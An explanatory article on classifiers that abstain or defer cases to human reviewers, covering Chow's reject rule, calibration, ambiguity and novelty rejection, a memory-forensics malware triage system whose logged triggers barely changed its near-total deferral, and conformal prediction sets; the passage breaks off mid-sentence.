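# Deferral and abstention by AI classifiers with recorded reasons

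## How a classifier declines to decide

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a scanned mark as one of the ten digits, or a bank transfer as "fraud" or "legitimate". An ordinary classifier returns a class for every input, even one that fits two classes about equally well or resembles nothing in its training data. In selective prediction, the system may decline to answer on some inputs. Declining to answer is abstention, and it becomes a deferral when the case then passes to someone or something else, usually a person. The reviewer is the person who decides a deferred case, such as an operator, analyst, examiner or clinician.

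Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe a classifier that can abstain as having two parts, a predictor that proposes a class and a rejector that decides whether to accept it. If the rejector works well, the classifier makes fewer mistakes in the answers it gives, still handles most cases, and leaves only a small share to people. These aims can conflict. A classifier that answers only the case it is surest of may make no mistakes, but it saves people almost no work.

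### Coverage and selective risk

Let f(x) stand for the class that the classifier proposes for an input x, and g(x) for the rejector's output: 1 to use the proposal, 0 to abstain. In the commonest design the rejector compares a confidence score with a threshold, and the usual score is the highest of the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the classes. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, define the two quantities that describe the performance of such a system:

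coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[loss(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

Here E means the average over all cases, Y is the true class, and the loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. Coverage is therefore the share of cases that the classifier decides itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. The table lists ten invented cases, such as scanned digits, in decreasing order of confidence. Each row shows the result of accepting that case and every case above it. The last column gives the total penalty, counting 1 for each error and 0.2 for each rejection.

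| Confidence | Proposed class | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% | 1.8 |
| 0.97 | wrong | 20% | 1 | 50% | 2.6 |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 1 | 33.3% | 2.4 |
| 0.93 | right | 40% | 1 | 25% | 2.2 |
| 0.90 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 0.86 | right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% | 1.8 |
| 0.82 | right | 70% | 1 | 14.3% | 1.6 |
| 0.68 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% | 2.4 |
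| 0.57 | right | 90% | 2 | 22.2% | 2.2 |
| 0.45 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% | 3.0 |

Without a reject option, the classifier gets three of the ten cases wrong. A threshold of 0.8 accepts the first seven, and the error rate on accepted cases falls from 30% to 14.3%. One of the three rejected cases, at 0.57, was right, so a reviewer now has to decide a case the classifier had already classified correctly. The mistake at 0.97 is still accepted, because a threshold high enough to catch it would reject almost everything else. Selective risk, the error rate on accepted cases, does not fall steadily as the threshold rises. At 20% coverage it is 50%, because one of the two accepted cases is the mistake at 0.97.

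A designer can choose the threshold in three ways, which Ruggieri and Pugnana set out as separate problems. The first is to cap selective risk and maximise coverage. The second is to set a minimum coverage and minimise risk, which in practice means finding the right percentile of the confidence scores on cases kept out of training. The third is to assign a penalty to each rejection and minimise the total penalty. In the table, a maximum risk of 15%, a minimum coverage of 70% and a rejection penalty of 0.2 all lead to a threshold between 0.68 and 0.82. The three methods agree here because the numbers are invented, and they seldom will on real data.

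### Chow's rule

The oldest approach assigns a penalty to abstaining. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, developed it in a 1957 paper on machines that read printed characters, and returned to it in a 1970 paper at IBM. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints both papers.

The rule follows from comparing the expected loss of answering with that of rejecting. Suppose the classifier's probabilities are correct, and let m be the highest of them for a given input. The system's best answer is the class with probability m, which is wrong with probability 1 − m. An error has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, so the expected loss of answering is 1 − m. Rejecting has a loss of 0.2 whatever the true class. The system should therefore reject when 1 − m is greater than 0.2, or equivalently when m is below 0.8. Because this rule chooses the action with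 the lower expected loss for every input, no other rule can have a lower average loss over all inputs.

For general costs, write Wₑ for an error, Wᵣ for a rejection and W꜀ for a correct answer. Answering costs W꜀m + Wₑ(1 − m), and this exceeds Wᵣ exactly when

m < 1 − t, where t = (Wᵣ − W꜀) / (Wₑ − W꜀).

With costs of 1, 0.2 and 0, t is 0.2 and the cut-off is 0.8.

Chow's 1957 design implemented the comparison in hardware. A magnet charged the ink of a printed character, a read head turned the character into an electrical signal, and a delay line held samples of that signal as a row of voltages. For every character in the alphabet, one station computed how probable those voltages would be if that character were on the paper. A second station, with one channel for each character and one for rejection, weighted the results by how common each character was and by the loss assigned to each possible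 mistake. A comparison station then chose the channel with the lowest expected loss, so it selected rejection by the same rule as any character. The losses could differ between mistakes. In Chow's example, misreading a four as an asterisk may matter less than misreading it as a nine.

In his 1970 paper, Chow examined how many rejections it takes to avoid an error. Rejected characters went to "rescan or manual inspection", and he observed that one rejection seldom avoids one error, because some of the rejected characters would have been classified correctly. He showed that t is the average number of errors avoided per additional rejection. At t = 0.2, five further rejections remove one error on average. The first rejections remove the most errors per case, and each further error takes more rejections to remove as the error rate falls. With two classes, even the first rejections remove at most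 one error for every two cases, since the higher of two probabilities cannot be less than a half. For the same reason, a two-class system never rejects anything once t exceeds 0.5. Under the rule, selective risk also cannot exceed t.

### Why the probabilities have to be right

All of this assumes that m is the true probability of being right. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right in about 80 of every 100 cases where its confidence is 0.8. To check this, one groups cases with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of right answers.

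Chow's rule can choose the action with the higher expected loss when a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.2. If a classifier assigns 0.9 to a group of cases but is right on only 70% of them, the rule accepts them at an expected loss of 0.3 each. If it assigns 0.7 to cases on which it is right 90% of the time, the rule sends them to a reviewer, although accepting them would have an expected loss of only 0.1 each. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows formally that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports advantages for this approach in classifying remote-sensing images.

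Designers set thresholds and check calibration on cases that the classifier did not train on, because confidence scores computed on the training cases can be worthless. In a 1972 paper reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, Donald Foley generated ten samples for each of two classes, with 28 features per sample, and drew both classes from the same distribution. When he projected the samples onto a plane, a straight line separated the two classes perfectly, even though any classifier would be wrong half the time on new data.

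Chow had noticed that if the probabilities are correct, one can calculate the error rate without knowing any true classes, by averaging 1 − m over the accepted cases. For the seven accepted cases in the table, this predicts 0.58 errors. One occurred, but seven cases are far too few to draw any conclusion from the difference. In 1972, Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell tried the calculation on normal distributions whose parameters they had to estimate from samples, and the calculated error was lower than the actual error. The estimated probabilities were too confident, and one could not detect this from the calculation alone.

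Calibration can only partly fix a system that relies on confidence scores. The standard method rescales the scores after training, so 0.97 might become 0.88 and 0.82 might become 0.74. This rescaling is monotone, meaning that it keeps the cases in the same order. It can correct the number of cases that fall below 0.8, which helps a system that uses Chow's cut-off. But it cannot move the misclassified case at 0.97 below the correctly classified case at 0.57, so the selective risk at any given coverage stays the same.

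Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure the shortfall against an ideal system that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. On the ten cases that ideal would reach 70% coverage with no errors, against one error in seven for the actual ordering. They divide the gap into five sources:

- randomness in the true classes, which no classifier can remove
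- the distance between the trained model and the best possible one
- ranking errors, where the score puts wrong answers above right ones
- statistical noise from a finite sample
- slack from the implementation or from a change in the data

They find that monotone calibration does little to close the gap because it rarely changes the ranking. A system that always rejects the least confident 30% gains almost nothing from it. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a good ranking is often sufficient for a rejector that only applies a threshold, and the scores need not be true probabilities. A designer therefore needs calibration if the threshold is derived from costs, but not if it is set as a percentile. A person who reads "82% confident" on a screen also needs the score to be calibrated.

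### Ambiguity and novelty

Training cases can be plotted as points on a graph, with circles in the upper left, diamonds in the lower right, and a diagonal line between them as the classifier's boundary. The two shapes mingle near the line. Ambiguity rejection means abstaining because the input fits two or more classes about equally well. On the graph, the system abstains on any new point within a band along the line. Novelty rejection means abstaining because the input is unlike the training data. A fence around all the circles and diamonds represents this rule, and the system abstains on any point outside it. A star in the far lower right corner, well beyond the last diamond, is outside the fence but also far from the line. A rejector that uses only the distance from the line will treat the star as an exceptionally clear diamond.

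One of Chow's examples shows how badly a confidence threshold can fail here. It has a single measurement and two equally common classes whose values follow bell curves of equal width. The optimal rule rejects a band around the midpoint between the two centres. With the centres two standard deviations apart and t at 0.2, the band extends about 0.69 standard deviations either side of the midpoint. Ambiguity rejection works well in this case, because the system rejects 33% of cases and its errors fall from 15.9% of all cases to 4.5%. But for a measurement six standard deviations from the midpoint, a value that either class would almost never produce, the same formula gives a top class probability above 0.99999. The value is extremely improbable under both classes, but the calculation keeps only the ratio between the two probabilities, which is enormous.

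Most common classifiers, including logistic regression and standard neural networks, learn how the class depends on the input but not how common each kind of input is, so they cannot detect novel inputs, as Hendrickx and colleagues explain. Detecting them requires a second test, such as an estimate of how densely the training cases lie around the new one. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a health-care system that uses an outlier detector to withhold predictions for patients younger than any in its training data. Prediction sets, which list every class that remains plausible, are another tool for separating ambiguous inputs from novel ones.

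### Trigger, cause and explanation

A classifier abstains when a case fails a test, such as a requirement that the top probability be at least 0.8. The failed test is called the trigger, and the reason code is the entry in the record that identifies it. A correct reason code describes what the program did. It does not explain why the case was difficult, and it may be of little use to the person who has to decide the case.

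Suppose a cheque reader assigns 0.55 to "4" and 0.40 to "9" and abstains. The trigger is low confidence. The cause might be a smudge, a customer who closes the tops of her fours, or a classifier too simple to use the detail that distinguishes the two digits. A second scan may remove the smudge but won't change the handwriting. The explanation given to the clerk could be "this may be a 4 or a 9; compare it with the amount in words", which helps whatever the cause is but doesn't identify it.

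Hendrickx and colleagues list the causes of ambiguity and novelty. Ambiguity can come from real overlap between the classes, from a missing feature that would have separated them, or from a model that can't fit the true boundary, such as one that draws a straight line where the boundary curves. More training data fixes none of these. Novelty can come from gaps in the training set, a broken sensor, a gradual change in the population, or an input designed to mislead the classifier. The log may contain the same short code for all of these causes.

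A classifier can decline to decide even when the case is not difficult. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty signals to deny service while its accuracy stays high. If such a model turned an applicant away, the reason code "low confidence" would be accurate but would conceal the real reason. Rabanser proposes calibration audits as part of the defence, because artificially low confidence on cases the model gets right is a form of miscalibration.

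The rejector's design limits what a system can record about why it abstained. If a separate filter screens inputs before they reach the classifier, it is clear which component stopped the case. If the rejector reads the classifier's scores, the log can include the score and the threshold. In a third design, a single model treats "reject" as an extra output alongside the classes, and classification and rejection affect each other during training. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that their effects are then indistinguishable, so an accurate reason code could record little more than the fact that the model abstained.

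Explanations for people are often feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its influence on the output. For a suspicious bank transfer, these might be +0.30 for the amount, +0.15 for a new device and −0.10 for the age of the account. Explanation stability is how little the attribution changes when the input, the random seed or the explanation method changes slightly. The seed matters because many methods estimate influence from random variations of the input. The choice of method matters because methods differ in how they treat a feature as absent, so they measure slightly different things. If changing the amount by one cent reorders the features, the explanation is of little use to a reviewer. But stability does not show that an explanation is accurate, since a method that returned the same attribution for every transfer would be perfectly stable.

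An attribution for the proposed class also does not explain why the system abstained. Ruggieri and Pugnana find the literature on explaining the rejector "rather limited". The methods they cite include counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have to change for the rejector to reverse its decision.

### The cases that reach the reviewer

A rejector is designed to send people the cases on which the classifier's evidence is weakest. One quality measure that Hendrickx and colleagues describe compares the classifier's error rate on rejected cases with its error rate on all cases. On the ten digits, the classifier is wrong on two in three rejected cases and three in ten overall, and a better rejector would raise the first figure. A reviewer who relies on the classifier's overall accuracy of 70% would therefore trust its proposals far too much on the deferred cases, where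 it is right one time in three.

Explanations are likely to be less reliable for the inputs a classifier defers on, because these tend to lie close to a decision boundary or far from the training data. Close to a boundary, a slight change to the input can switch the proposed class from "4" to "9", and the attribution then explains "9" instead. Far from the training data, an attribution describes how the classifier behaves in a region where no training example corrected it.

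The reviewer may have no advantage either. If two classes overlap because the recorded features cannot separate them, a person who looks at the same features faces the same overlap, though a doctor who can order another test is in a better position. Chow's rule ignores this difference because it assigns the same penalty to every rejection. Suppose the 0.2 penalty accounts only for the reviewer's time, and the reviewer gets 30% of the deferred cases wrong. A deferral then carries an expected penalty of 0.5, so the classifier should keep every case on which its top probability is at least 0.5, whereas the original rule would have deferred everything below 0.8. The reviewer's error rate will also vary from case to case, which is why learning to defer trains the rejector on the reviewer's expected errors as well as the classifier's.

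## Computer memory forensics: a system that logs why it deferred

A memory snapshot is a copy of a computer's working memory at one moment. It holds the running programs, the code libraries they have loaded and their open network connections, and investigators use it to find malware that never writes itself to disk. Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues (2026), in *When "Benign" Is Unverified*, built a system that sorts Windows memory snapshots into likely malicious and likely benign, and logs the trigger when it sends one to an analyst. The system sent nearly all the snapshots to an analyst, and still did so after the team switched the triggers off, so the triggers it logged had made almost no difference to the outcome.

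### Three scores and a review band

The system first runs Volatility 3, an open-source program that extracts lists of processes, memory regions and connections from a snapshot. It joins these into a graph, where a link might connect a process to the one that started it. It then computes three scores from the graph, each between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning greater risk.

The first score is a probability of malware from a neural network trained on both malware and benign snapshots. The team rescaled this probability after training to try to calibrate it. The second score comes from a pair of one-class encoders, one trained only on snapshots labelled malware and the other only on snapshots labelled benign. Each encoder measures how close a new snapshot lies to the centre of its class, and the score rises with the malware encoder's output minus the benign encoder's. The third score comes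 from fixed rules that give each process points for suspicious signs, such as code injected into its memory or a connection that looks like contact with an attacker's server. The highest total for any process sets the score.

A weighted average then fuses the three:

fused score = 0.35 × classifier + 0.40 × encoder pair + 0.25 × rules

The provisional output is "likely malicious" if the fused score is 0.65 or above and "likely benign" if it is below 0.40. Snapshots with scores in between go to an analyst. Suppose the classifier gives a malware probability of 0.9 and the other two scores are both 0.5. The fused score is 0.315 + 0.200 + 0.125 = 0.64, so the snapshot goes to an analyst despite the classifier's high score. With the other two scores at 0.5, the system would give a verdict only if the classifier's score were at least about 0.93 or below about 0.21.

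### The four triggers

After computing the fused score, the system runs four tests. If any test fires, a gate replaces the provisional output with "needs analyst review" and logs which tests fired.

- Dropout variance: the classifier's probability varies too much when the system runs it repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off.
- Ensemble variance: the probability varies too much between copies of the network trained from different random seeds.
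- Low margin: the two encoders give nearly equal outputs.
- Disagreement: the classifier and the encoder pair point to different classes.

The system ignores disagreement when the classifier's probability is saturated, meaning very close to 0 or 1. Chudasama and colleagues reason that an overconfident classifier is not evidence of uncertainty. However, this exception means the system can miss cases that a disagreement test could catch, where the classifier is confidently wrong and the encoders contradict it.

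The system assigns a separate output, "anomalous unknown", when neither encoder recognises a snapshot, meaning both encoder outputs fall below a fixed floor. This is novelty rejection, whereas the review band is closer to ambiguity rejection. The system assigns this label before the gate runs, so the gate can overwrite it.

Because of the order of these steps, the list of triggers cannot show whether a trigger changed the outcome. This is an inference from the algorithm, and three versions of the invented case illustrate it. In the first, the fused score is 0.64 and dropout variance fires. The log lists dropout variance, but the snapshot would have gone to review anyway. In the second, the classifier gives 0.95 instead of 0.9, which raises the fused score to 0.6575 and changes the provisional output to "likely malicious". Dropout variance fires again and changes the outcome, but the list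 of triggers is the same as in the first. In the third, the fused score is 0.64 and nothing fires. The snapshot still goes to review, but the list is empty because the band has no reason code of its own. An analyst could find the cause only by comparing the fused score, which the system also outputs, with the limits of the band.

### Switching the gates off

The team ran the system on 43 snapshots, 25 labelled malware and 18 labelled benign. It sent 42 (97.7%) to analysts and marked the remaining one "anomalous unknown". It gave no verdict on any snapshot, so its coverage was zero. Its selective risk is undefined because that measure counts errors only among accepted cases, and there were none.

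An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what changes. In an ablation that disabled every gate, 41 of the 43 snapshots (95.3%) still went to review because their fused scores lay between 0.40 and 0.65. The other two were "anomalous unknown". The table reconstructs what happened to each snapshot from the published counts for the two runs and the logged triggers.

| Output before the gate | Trigger logged | Final output | Snapshots |
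|---|---|---|---|
| Review, because the score was in the band | yes | Review | 41 |
| Review, because the score was in the band | no | Review | 0 |
| Anomalous unknown | yes | Review | 1 |
| Anomalous unknown | no | Anomalous unknown | 1 |
| Likely malicious or likely benign | yes or no | – | 0 |

All 41 snapshots in the band also had a recorded trigger, and the trigger did not change the result in any of them. The algorithm allows an empty list, but none occurred in this collection.

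The gates changed only one output, and the published scores show which snapshot it was. It was labelled malware and scored 0.011 on the malware encoder and 0.000 on the benign encoder. These were the lowest scores in the collection on each encoder, so it must be one of the two snapshots that neither encoder recognised. Its margin was also only 0.011, which triggered the low-margin gate. The gate replaced the informative output "anomalous unknown" with a review for low margin. Because a snapshot that resembles both classes can get the same code, an analyst reading that code could not tell whether the snapshot was ambiguous or novel.

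Chudasama and colleagues conclude that the gates "do not cause the abstention", but the ablation supports a narrower claim. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), a paper on the logic of causes, discusses the but-for test used in injury cases, which counts an act as a cause only if the injury would not have happened without it. The test gives the wrong answer when two causes are each enough to produce the result. If lightning strikes a forest and someone also drops a match, either one alone would have burned the forest, so the test counts neither as a cause. The paper's remedy is to check whether the fire depends on one cause when the other is absent.

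Another test of the memory system would remove the review band and keep the gates. The team did not report this test, but its result can be worked out from the algorithm. None of the four triggers depends on the band, and the gate overrides any verdict, so the same 42 snapshots would have gone to review. The gates were therefore sufficient to cause the deferrals, even though they were not necessary, so the reported ablation alone cannot answer the objection that the gates were too strict.

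Better evidence comes from a test in which the team ran the classifier without gates and with a narrower ambiguity range, from 0.632 to 0.712. It decided 41 of the 43 snapshots and agreed with the label on 22 (53.7%). Calling all 41 malware would have agreed with the label on 25. A more permissive policy would have produced verdicts, but there is little sign that they would have been useful.

Disabling the gates recovered no answers on the memory snapshots, but removing an abstention option can recover answers in other systems. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) examines language models that chose "Unknown" on logic problems that had a definite answer. When rerun on these problems without that option, the models answered between 52.5% and 83.4% correctly. Guessing between the two remaining answers would get about half right, so 52.5% is little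 better than chance, but 83.4% suggests that the option had suppressed answers the model could have given.

### A trigger that nearly always fires

Dropout variance fired on 41 of the 43 snapshots. It fired with low margin on 28, alone on 12, and with both low margin and disagreement on one. Low margin alone triggered the one remaining deferral. None of the published combinations includes ensemble variance. A reason code that appears on almost every case does not help an analyst tell cases apart.

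Dropout variance can indicate which predictions are more likely to be wrong. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested three models that predicted whether students would answer questions correctly, and deferred the fifth of predictions with the highest dropout variance. The error rate on the deferred predictions was 1.45 to 1.60 times the rate on those the models kept. This comparison was possible because a percentile threshold guarantees that the system keeps some cases. Chudasama and colleagues used a fixed threshold and their system kept no cases, so they had nothing to compare the deferred cases with.

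A badly placed threshold can also cause mass deferral even when a system's scores separate the classes. Nti (2026), in *EGAMA-RC*, tested another malware triage system on three datasets. With a fixed novelty threshold, the system flagged all 8,790 test samples from one dataset, CIC-MalMem-2022, as novel. Nti attributes this to an overly strict threshold, not to real novelty in the samples. Recalibrating the novelty rule raised coverage across the three datasets from 64.65% to 93.12%, while the error rate on accepted samples fell from 0.20% to 0.14%. Two of the system's triggers for escalating a case, disagreement between models and variance between their probabilities, never fired at the thresholds Nti set.

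Nti's system assigns the "novel" label by comparing the pattern of confidence, entropy, margin, variance and disagreement in the models' outputs with the average pattern for each known malware family. It does not compare the memory contents directly, so a sample could get the label because the models' outputs were unusually uncertain, even if its contents resembled known malware.

### Benign labels that nobody verified

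Chudasama and colleagues attribute their system's failure to its training labels. Their 43 snapshots come mostly from a public dataset that *MalVol-25* (Dunsin, Ghanem and Palmieri, 2025) describes, with further captures added. The dataset's builders took a snapshot of a virtual machine, ran a piece of malware on it, and took a second snapshot. They did this for 15 types of malware, which gave 30 snapshots, and checked the results with Volatility and by hand. Three researchers worked on both the dataset and the later study.

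A snapshot counted as benign because it was in the folder for machines without a virus. No independent check had established that those machines were free of suspicious activity, and the fixed rules contradicted the label on all 18 benign snapshots. Any one of several suspicious signs is enough for a contradiction, but the rules also put at least 11 of the 15 benign snapshots in the original pairs in the two highest of four risk bands. Those 15 averaged 11.73 signs of code injection, compared with 10.93 for the infected snapshots. For the WannaCry ransomware, the snapshot from before the infection showed nine such signs and the one from after showed seven.

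None of this proves that the supposedly clean machines were infected. Security software injects code into other programs for legitimate reasons, and the rules may react to that. Copying memory while a computer is running can also produce inconsistent records, because different parts are copied at different moments. Some machines may also have been compromised before the experiment. The study cannot determine how much each explanation contributes, and nobody has measured the rules' error rate. The study claims only that the benign labels are unverified.

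This affects deferral through the encoders. The benign encoder was trained on machines that showed many of the same signs as the infected ones, so the two encoders ended up measuring nearly the same thing. Their median outputs were 0.636 and 0.646, and the outputs differed by less than 0.05 on 30 of the 43 snapshots. The encoder pair has the largest weight in the fused score, but the score uses only the difference between their outputs, so the pair could do little to move a snapshot out of the review band. If the benign training snapshots may already contain malware, an infected machine may also not look novel.

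This explanation is plausible but untested, because the team had no verified benign snapshots to train a second version on. The collection may also have been too small for any network to learn from. The team rescaled the classifier's probabilities using only eight snapshots, and even on those the rescaled probabilities were worse than assigning 0.5 to everything. In the 14 complete pairs, the classifier scored the infected snapshot higher in nine, tied in four and scored it lower in one, although it had trained on all of them. A much simpler statistical model using features derived from the rules ordered 11 pairs correctly, without having seen the pair in question. Fourteen pairs are too few to separate such results reliably. If a model truly ordered three pairs in four correctly, a test on 14 pairs would detect this about half the time, and the team calculates that a test would need 28 pairs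 to detect it 80% of the time.

The deferral rate, 42 out of 43, is less uncertain, with a 95% interval of 88% to 100%. However, that interval applies to this collection of related virtual machines, and the rate could differ on other computers.

Unverified labels can also make a system defer too little. Chudasama and colleagues repeated their audit on CIC-MalMem-2022, which has 58,596 rows of features but no original snapshots, so they used simpler models with the same review band and a disagreement gate. These sent only 0.16% of rows to review. Every benign row contained at least one injected memory region, so here too the rules would have contradicted every benign label. The classes differed mostly in how busy the computers were. The average number of code libraries loaded per program was enough to rank a malware row and a benign row correctly about 99.7% of the time.

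The models had learned to tell one set of machines from another, and they did so with stable, confident scores, which none of the triggers responds to. Nti's system accepted 98% of its test samples from this dataset and made no errors on them, and the same difference between machines may explain some of that success. Nti also tested the models on malware families he had kept out of training, but this would not reveal the problem, because the benign machines stay the same whichever family he leaves out.

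Building a verified benign class takes more work than taking a snapshot before the malware runs. Chudasama and colleagues propose building each machine from known-good installation media and pausing it before copying its memory. The builders would then match the loaded code against a list of trusted files, and a named examiner would review whatever remained unexplained. Taking two snapshots of the unchanged machine would help identify noise, since a sign that appears in only one is unlikely to be a property of the machine.

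### Deferral as a cost

"A system that defers often is expensive, not safe", Chudasama and colleagues write, and they report the deferral rate as a drawback. Their own system illustrates this, since it deferred every snapshot. That was reasonable given its poor scores. Under Chow's rule, a classifier that is right on only 54% of cases, with no indication of which ones, should reject everything if a rejection is penalized a fifth as much as an error. But an analyst with no classifier would also have had to examine every snapshot, so the system saved no work.

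Examiners have little time for that work. In 2022, *An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics in their investigations*, by the police inspectorate for England and Wales (HMICFRS), found a national backlog of more than 25,000 devices waiting for examination. In such a service, sending every case to an examiner mostly means adding it to a queue.

A deferral can still be useful if it helps the analyst order the queue or begin the examination. The system provides the rule results and pointers to the original Volatility output, which remain usable whatever the networks output. Its scores are much less useful for ordering the queue, since the classifier ranks a random malware-labelled snapshot above a random benign-labelled one 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

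Chudasama and colleagues ask for the deferral rate to be reported with coverage, a gate ablation and an estimate of how often a malware verdict would be right at realistic infection rates. If one computer in a hundred were infected, the classifier alone would raise about 70 false alarms for every real detection.

Gate ablation can also show whether a single trigger is worth including. Nti compared a set of fixed thresholds with a hybrid that adds a confidence cut-off derived from held-out cases. On 152,000 test samples, the cut-off sent 773 more to review. The published error rates imply that it prevented only two or three errors among the accepted samples. Adding it makes sense only where preventing one error justifies several hundred more reviews.

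## Telling low confidence from novelty: prediction sets and network attacks

In the memory system, the code "low margin" could mean that a snapshot resembled both classes or neither. Conformal prediction can distinguish these cases because it tests each class separately, so a snapshot can fit one class, both or neither. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed the method, which works on top of almost any classifier.

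### From calibration cases to a prediction set

Suppose a classifier labels network connections as "attack" or "normal". The designer sets aside 99 calibration cases, which are connections with known labels that the classifier did not train on. The designer also chooses a nonconformity score, which measures how strange a connection looks with a given label. The score could be 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the label, or the distance to the nearest training case with that label. The designer then computes the score of each calibration case with its true label.

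The label of a new connection is unknown, so the system tries both. It computes the score that the connection would have as an attack and counts the calibration cases that score at least as high. This gives a p-value for the label:

p-value = (calibration cases at least as strange + 1) / (calibration cases + 1)

If 39 of the 99 calibration cases are at least as strange, the p-value is 40/100, or 0.40. If only one is, the p-value is 0.02. The system repeats the calculation for the label "normal". The prediction set contains every label whose p-value is above ε, an error level the designer fixed in advance. At an error level of 0.05, the set excludes any label that would put the connection among the strangest 5% of cases.

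Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, use these sets to build a two-class classifier that abstains unless the set contains exactly one label. They treat a set with two labels as ambiguity rejection and an empty set as novelty rejection, the two kinds that Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish.

| p-value for "attack" | p-value for "normal" | Prediction set at 0.05 | Output |
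|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.02 | attack | "attack" |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | attack, normal | abstain: ambiguity |
| 0.04 | 0.03 | empty | abstain: novelty |

The reason code depends on the error level as well as the connection. At a level of 0.02, the third connection's prediction set would contain both labels, and the connection would count as ambiguous. At 0.035, the set would contain only "attack", and the system would label it an attack. Logging both p-values lets a reviewer see this. Conformal prediction also summarizes each result with credibility, which is the higher p-value, and confidence, which is 1 minus the lower p-value when there are two classes. The third connection has a credibility of 0.04 and a confidence of 0.97. A reviewer who saw only "97% confidence" would not learn that both labels fit poorly and about equally.

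### What the guarantee covers

At an error level of 0.05, the set contains the true label at least 95% of the time if the new connection and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. The new connection, with its true label, is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking by strangeness, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five strangest. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are not calibrated. A poor classifier produces more sets with two labels, but its sets still miss the true label no more than 5% of the time.

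The 95% applies to all cases, including those on which the system abstains. With two classes, a two-label set always contains the true label and an empty set never does. The remaining misses all fall on the cases that the system decides:

error rate on decided cases = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets

At an error level of 0.05, about 500 of 10,000 connections have prediction sets that miss the true label. If 1% of the sets are empty and 30% have two labels, the empty sets account for 100 of the misses. The other 400 fall among the 6,900 decided connections, whose sets have one label, for an error rate of 5.8%. If 80% of the sets had two labels and none were empty, all 500 misses would fall among 2,000 decided connections, and the error rate there would be 25% even though the guarantee would still hold.

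An operator can estimate this error rate without true labels by counting the empty and one-label sets in a batch. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the exchangeability assumption holds. If a new kind of attack is confidently labeled "normal", the estimate does not reflect the mistake.

The calibration cases may also be an unlucky sample. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that earlier papers ignored this when they applied the formula to a fixed calibration set. To be sure with probability 1 − δ that no more than a share ε of all sets miss the true label, the designer has to run the system at a stricter level:

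stricter level = ε − √(ln(1/δ) / 2h)

Here h is the number of calibration cases. For an error level of 0.05 and 95% certainty, the formula allows a level of 0.038 when h is 10,000 but only 0.011 when h is 1,000. When h is 500, the result is negative, so this formula cannot provide the assurance.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to each class separately. If 2% of connections are attacks, a system could miss every attack and still include the true label 98% of the time. The usual remedy is to test whether a connection could be an attack by comparing it only with calibration cases that were attacks, which gives each class its own guarantee. But the operator then can't calculate the error rate for attacks on which the system makes a decision, because that requires the share of attacks with empty sets, and nobody knows which connections with empty sets are attacks.

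Some classifiers have to reject many cases at any error level. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour method on a dataset of chemicals, and at most about 40% of its prediction sets had exactly one label. Raising the error level first turns two-label sets into one-label sets, and eventually one-label sets into empty ones. Two levels can therefore reject the same share of cases for different reasons, and the lower level has the lower error rate.

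### Why an empty set does not prove novelty

Ordinary connections also get empty sets. If the classifier is accurate, the set almost always excludes the wrong label, so when it also excludes the true label, it is nearly always empty. Suppose the error level is 0.05, and 10 connections in 10,000 are of a new kind and all get empty sets. Up to about 500 ordinary connections may get empty sets too, in which case only about 2% of the "novelty" codes would be correct. The share of empty sets in a batch is better evidence of novelty than a single empty set. Apart from chance, that share should not exceed the error level, so a batch with 15% empty sets suggests that the new connections differ from the calibration cases.

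The meaning of an empty set also depends on the nonconformity score. If the score is the distance to the nearest training case with the same label, a connection far from all the training data scores high under both labels, and its set is empty. This score would have given an empty set to the star in the far corner of the earlier graph. If the score is instead based on the classifier's probability, and 95% of the calibration cases have a probability of at least 0.8 for their true label, then at an error level of 0.05 a label stays in the set only if its probability is roughly 0.8 or more. A connection with 0.55 for "attack" and 0.45 for "normal" loses both labels and gets the code for novelty, although it is a borderline case. A strange connection with 0.999 for "normal" keeps that one label, so the system classifies it without deferring.

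With that cut-off, no set can contain two labels, because two probabilities of 0.8 would add up to more than 1. A weaker classifier might have a cut-off of 0.3, and then no set could be empty, because one of the two probabilities is always at least 0.5. So if the system compares both labels with the same calibration scores, it can return only one of the two reason codes at a given error level. That code depends on the classifier's accuracy and has little to do with whether the inputs are ambiguous or novel.

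### What the Calibrated Explanations library returns

Calibrated Explanations' *Reject Policy Guide* documents an open-source Python library that explains a classifier's predictions and can reject cases by this method. The library's default score for two classes is the one based on the classifier's probability, so the codes it returns have the weakness just described. An alternative score, "ensured", adds the width of an uncertainty interval around the probability. A wide interval makes both labels look stranger, so this score can return both kinds of rejection at the same error level. It would detect novel inputs only if their intervals were wider.

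The user chooses one of four policies. `NONE` switches rejection off, and `FLAG` processes every case and marks the rejected ones. `ONLY_REJECTED` and `ONLY_ACCEPTED` process only the cases in their names. Under the last three, the library returns a set of metadata with the results:
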